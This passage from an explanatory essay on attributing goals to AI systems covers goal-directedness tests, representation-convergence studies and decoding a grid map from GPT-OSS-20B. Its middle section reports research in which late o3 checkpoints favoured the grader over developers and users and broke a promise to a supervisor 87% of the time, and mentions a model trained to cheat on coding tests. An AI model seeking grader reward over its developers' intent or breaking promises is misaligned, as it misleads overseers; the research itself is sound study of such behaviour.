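Everitt and colleagues estimated ability on these tasks by recording, for example, how many arrangements a model could think of and how often it built the wrong tower when told exactly what to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the larger task, but no more than expected from their results on the separate tasks, so they scored highly.

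The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a different kind of test, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is to some extent an intrinsic property of a model. The similar rankings are evidence that the result doesn't depend on which task they chose, though all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks. But the score does depend on how they divide a task into steps, and a full score under one division doesn't guarantee a full score under another.

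They note that a company may have trained its model to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. A model that measures each block only once is half-hearted about the user's task but may be doing what its trainers rewarded. The rule "use the designer's variables" doesn't settle whose variables to use here, because the trainer and the person writing the prompt each designed part of the situation.

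### Graders, users and developers

Training might also give a model the goal of scoring highly with the grader, the automated process that assigns reward. This goal is hard to detect, because a model that has it behaves the same as one with the goal its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two goals by changing models' beliefs. They studied checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

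The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer its opposite, while the other learned the reverse. They chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what people and graders wanted but never how AI models behaved, so that the copies had no such behavior to imitate.

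The opposition between the two parties was essential. In early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. With opposed preferences, a model has to side with somebody. Let $p$ be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

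$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, this gap grew during training whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. If a late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. If it had learned the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions, measured in log-odds, therefore grew from about 0.7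 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

This experiment resembles the test in *Discovering Agents*, except that it changes the model's beliefs about what its actions lead to instead of the facts. It also shows that what a builder intended can differ from what training selected for. If the builder's intention determines a system's goal, the late checkpoint's goal is whatever OpenAI wanted from it, but if selection does, the goal is a high score from the grader, since that is what the algorithm reinforced. When these two goals conflicted over the promise, the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. Selection therefore predicts o3's behavior better than intention does, though neither would have predicted that a network in CoinRun would run past the coin.

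The measure doesn't show whether o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests that one might find out by convincing the model that the grader's verdict no longer affects anything and seeing whether it still complies.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three goals correctly. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it would also make a negative result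 for an unfamiliar model hard to interpret. A stronger check used a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The researchers chose the list of parties themselves, so they are modellers here and, in OpenAI's case, also builders. They defend the list by arguing that the grader, the user and the developer are natural abstractions in the model's environment, which any capably trained model has reason to represent because they score it, talk to it and shape it. They included EU law as a contrast because it has no such role. The results offer some support, because a model with no concept of a grader could hardly have responded so consistently to documents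 about one. But Højmark and colleagues accept that a party they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, might have more influence than the grader. They also warn that further reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts into ones that ordinary documents can't describe.

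## Experiments on what trained networks represent

Højmark and colleagues assumed that any capable model would have concepts of a grader, a user and a developer. If separately trained networks generally come to represent the world with the same variables, an observer could build the class of admissible rewards from those variables instead of having to choose which variables to use. An observer could also examine a single system's internal variables and admit only the rewards they can express. Researchers have run experiments on both ideas.

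### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network's representation of an input is the list of numbers its units produce at some layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of the same world, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should end up representing the same things as similar.

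The main argument is that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world where every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, captures an event completely. They consider networks that learn to tell observations made close together in time from unrelated ones. Such a network comes to measure the similarity of two things, $a$ and $b$, up to a constant, by

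$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together. These probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences if neither leaves anything out, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out a great deal, and Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit how far representations converge.

Two networks have different units, so nobody can compare their representations number by number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items that are most similar to it in the first network and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ most similar in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

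$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With ten neighbours per item, unrelated representations would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, which means fewer than two of the ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also limited the hypothesis to systems trained for many tasks, since a system that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

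### What the networks share

Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of items, whether close or far apart. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this score rises with the size of the networks even if their representations are unrelated. Long lists of numbers resemble one another by chance when there are few items to compare. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

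To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the best match each time. If $c$ is the score that shuffled captions exceed only 5% of the time, a score $s$ becomes $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or zero if $s$ is below $c$. Across 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, a weaker claim they called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, but found little evidence that networks converge on the overall arrangement.

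However, the two scores differ in more than scale, because CKA depends on distances and neighbour overlap does not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a global score that does not depend on distances either. For each network, all the items are joined into the tree with the shortest total length, and the score counts the links that two networks' trees have in common. All 204 pairings shared more links than expected by chance, and better models generally shared more.

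You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its distance. Under one strict version of this rule, both scores fell to less than 6% of their original level. That version removed more than 99% of the credit for a link whose length differed by 5%, so the size of the fall isn't very informative. Better models also lost much of their advantage as the rule became stricter, which is more informative.

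Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared, so the tree score is mostly another measure of local agreement. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, either halfway through the networks or at the end, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. It therefore remains open whether networks converge on an overall arrangement.

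Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how strict the tests are. Two networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but networks can have the same neighbours and different distances. In a simple mathematical model, they prove that two learners with different training objectives end up with the same ordering of distances, but not the same distances. An admissible class based on what networks share would therefore depend on how the observer tested for it.

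The result would also depend on how finely the observer compared the networks. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million, but the two networks' nearest neighbours were almost never the same. For a picture of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour in a large collection may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a few hundred words.

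Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall is unavoidable, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together and harder to match. But Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable. Vision and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

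This suggests a class of rewards that both kinds of network could express. The class would include a reward for photographing a car, but might not include one for photographing it at a particular angle, and would probably exclude rewards for an exact sequence of twitches. Limiting rewards to this class wouldn't settle the dispute between the two experimenters in the corridor, because "has the cheese" and "is at the left end" are both broad categories that a capable network would probably represent.

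Language models also seem to have less in common at the stage where they choose an answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

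The first figure is weak evidence of shared concepts. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues' work also suggests that uncorrected scores will be high when there are only a few hundred problems and each representation contains more than a thousand numbers. The drop in the later layers is harder to dismiss, because they are as wide as the earlier ones. If the drop is real, any similarity in how the networks represent a problem doesn't extend to the processing that leads to an answer, where one would expect a goal to have its effect.

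### Shared data or a shared world

Koepke and colleagues say that networks trained on overlapping internet data can be expected to agree on broad categories. If so, the shared data may explain the agreement, and networks trained on different data might have learned different variables.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a way to test this. Researchers train many networks so that two networks share a proportion $\alpha$ of the training examples in every category, then vary $\alpha$ to see how similar the representations become. In separate experiments, they vary the overlap between tasks. According to Usama and Chang, the work shows that overlap in data and overlap in tasks both cause networks to become more similar.

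*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent related concepts. Concepts related by topic reliably had similar representations in three of the models, but synonyms did only in Mistral. This suggests that the similarities reflect which words appear together in the training text more than what the words mean, though the study does not settle the question.

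The result is less damaging to the Platonic hypothesis than it seems, since the theory of Huh and colleagues predicts that networks learn what occurs together. But people decide what to photograph and write about, so a class of rewards taken from networks trained on their output may partly reflect the distinctions that people found worth making. Even if two training sets have no examples in common, people have usually sorted both into the same categories. On Searle's test, a limit derived this way would still be observer-relative, although nobody chose it deliberately.

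An experiment with simulated environments avoids part of this problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained world models on five simulations, which included mazes, a rope and a pile of small particles. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from recent states and actions. Each one had a fixed vision network, which turned images into features, and a predictor, which learned from those features. The vision networks came from the DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE families, which use a transformer design, and the ResNet family, which uses an older, convolutional one.

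Li and colleagues measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with the DINOv2 predictor, which planned best overall. After one round of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that fed them. By the tenth round, those using SigLIP and MAE had often become more alike, so their similarity was not simply inherited from the vision networks. The predictor that used ResNet showed no clear convergence. Li and colleagues suggest that its design may be the reason, but it also planned worse in most of the environments.

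They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only the small networks that connected them. The table shows how often the combination reached its target in two navigation tasks.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
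| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The PointMaze results are impressive because layers that had never trained together could usually guide the system to its target with only a light translation between them. In Wall, combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in that task. But the MAE predictor alone reached the target more than half the time, so its early layers must have contained enough information for its own later layers. The other predictors apparently couldn't use that information in the same form.

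These experiments show that learning to predict the same world can make representations more alike, but they don't fully separate the influence of the world from that of the data. All the predictors had the same design and were trained on the same simulated runs, and the vision networks had already been trained on photographs taken by people. Training the predictors for longer, up to 50 rounds, didn't make them steadily more alike.

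### What a shared variable stands for

To attribute a goal using a shared variable, an observer also has to know what the variable stands for. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between networks can't establish this. They rely on an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the facts fit equally well if the state represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, in which case there is no error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

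A second network might have a matching state and confuse the same horses with dogs. Its similarity score would be perfect, but the score would give us no reason to prefer either "dog" or "looks like a dog" as a description of what the state represents. The choice matters for goals, because a system that wants dogs and one that wants whatever looks like a dog would behave differently if both could turn on a light.

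Landau and Keren think the answer has to come from what the state does for the system. On theories based on selection, a state's content depends on its history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more permissive theory, on which learning and feedback can also give a state its content. Swampman would have no settled representations when the lightning created him, but would acquire them as he learned from success and failure. On this approach, researchers would have to find out which later parts of a network use a state, and what for.

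Landau and Keren also present Gröger and colleagues' correction as a practical example of the disjunction problem, but it doesn't seem to be one. Shuffling captions shows how much similarity can arise by chance, not whether a state that responds to dogs and a few horses represents only the dogs. They mainly dispute the suggestion that converging networks recover the structure of reality itself. A limit on rewards doesn't need that much, because it is enough for observers to be able to translate one another's variables. They would still need to know what those variables stand for to predict behaviour in cases where the difference between dogs and dog-like horses matters.

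### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for such states in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had asked to walk to a goal square. They recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a decoder, a separate small network, to use this activity and a square's coordinates to label the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or outside the grid.

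The decoder labelled about 70 to 76% of squares correctly. It found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled nearby squares as the goal too. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in a 15-by-15 grid. The model's activity therefore contained approximate information about the layout of its surroundings.

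A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes, since a bad move may be a sensible attempt to reach the place where the model wrongly places the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. But a wrong map would make some bad moves look good by chance. Over all moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better. If the map were exactly what the model believed, the map should have predicted it better. Arghal and colleagues plausibly suggest that reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal loses information.

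Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity before and after it reasoned. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from the activity after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from the activity before. It did better on longer sequences with the activity from before reasoning, and predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1% of cases, but this is a low baseline because routes through a grid often repeat the same move. They conclude that the model has a rough plan before it reasons, and that reasoning shifts its activity towards the next step.

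These results don't show that the model uses the map or the plan. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the decoders had read the map, didn't change the choices. The information at those positions may be a by-product, or the model may store several copies of it.

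Usama and Chang found a similar gap between reading information from a model and changing its behaviour. They trained a classifier on one language model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common result. Removing the part of the activity that the classifier relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers.

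The map may also reflect what the prompt mentioned rather than the model's goal. Arghal and colleagues had told the model where the goal square was, so decoding its position from the model shows that the model had processed the prompt. The useless key that the model sometimes fetched would be a better test. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the map decoder had no label for a key, so it could not have shown whether the model represented the key as it represented the goal.

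### Two tasks and a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone will find a goal by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, and the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used a classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task the network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

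This inference is too strong. A simpler test would probably have succeeded: run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it separates correctly. A network's weights determine how it sorts the points, so if that test works, the weights contain the answer and the classifier failed to extract it.

If the networks had a hidden layer, the classifier's failure is easy to explain, because reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the weights of a linear network can also be changed in infinitely many other ways that cancel out between layers. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples would struggle to learn that all these lists are equivalent. Multiplying the layers' weights together would remove the problem, because the product is the same for every equivalent list.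 If there was no hidden layer, the weights describe the boundary between the clouds almost directly, and the failure would suggest that the two tasks needed similar boundaries.

The experiment therefore shows that comparing raw weights across networks is a poor method. It is much less informative about decoders like Arghal and colleagues', which read the activity of a single network whose units stay in the same order. It also does not undermine neighbour overlap, which gives the same result however the units are arranged. It is doubtful, too, that separating clouds of points gives a network a goal, since the network takes no actions in an environment.

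A more general objection is that goals are multiply realisable. Different systems can pursue cheese by entirely different mechanisms, and one system may have several. Xu and Rivera's attempt to recognise goal-directedness with a trained classifier depends on the examples having something in common, which a new system might lack. The objection counts against a universal detector, but researchers can still discover how one particular mouse finds cheese.

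Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that some goals are partly outside the system. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. An astronaut who thinks of her destination as the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. A decoder applied to the mouse would find "yellow", much as the network trained with a yellow line went to a yellow gem.

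If this is right, nobody can read the whole goal from the network's internals alone. The goal could still be independent of any observer, because what the network's representations refer to in its environment isn't a matter of opinion. But researchers would have to specify which environment counts. Yellow things were cheese where the mouse learned, but they might be lemons in a new room. The mouse would then be looking for cheese according to its training environment and lemons according to its present one.

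A system may also lack any single state that represents its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, whatever the goal was. A decoder designed to detect only the goal's location might miss this progress signal.

### Choosing a decoder

If researchers overcame these problems and could list the variables a system uses, the list would at least not depend on what an experimenter happened to record. In the corridor, researchers could alter the mouse's internal signal for the cheese's position. The cheese-seeking mouse would then turn the other way, while the always-left mouse would still turn left, even if its brain kept track of the cheese. The cheese reward would therefore be inadmissible for the always-left mouse, and the two experimenters would have to agree.

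Researchers would have more trouble ruling out the left-end reward. The always-left mouse presumably has an internal signal for its next move, and altering that signal would change what it does. In GPT-OSS-20B, decoders could read the next move, among other things. If such signals count among a mouse's own variables, the trivial reward becomes admissible again, so researchers would need a reason to exclude them. MacDermott and colleagues suggested a similar exclusion, leaving a system's actions out of the variables in their score.

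The results also depend on the decoder. The small network that Arghal and colleagues used as a decoder labelled up to 76% of squares correctly, but a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted activity, labelled 39% correctly on the same grids. With the linear decoder alone, they would have had little reason to think that the model contained a map. A very powerful decoder could mislead them in the opposite direction. The model's activity carries information from the text of the grid, so such a decoder could use it to work out a route that the model had never computed. A sufficiently complicated decoder could even find a map in the molecules of Searle's wall.

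To guard against decoders that solve the maze themselves, Arghal and colleagues used plan decoders of three sizes. The largest was not consistently the best, which suggests that the decoders weren't doing this. Millhouse's requirement that a short program do the translating would serve a similar purpose. Both precautions are sensible, but someone still has to decide how simple a decoder must be.

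Arghal and colleagues also chose the decoder's labels. They could have added a label for the key, or replaced "goal" with "the square that the prompt mentions last". Testing whether a variable affects behaviour would rule out some labels, but only ones that somebody had thought to try.

A system's own variables would give an invariant class if every decoder below a stated level of complexity found the same variables, and if altering them changed the system's behaviour. Researchers can check both conditions in a single network. In GPT-OSS-20B, the linear decoder and the small neural network decoder produced very different maps, and altering the activity they read from did not change the model's moves.
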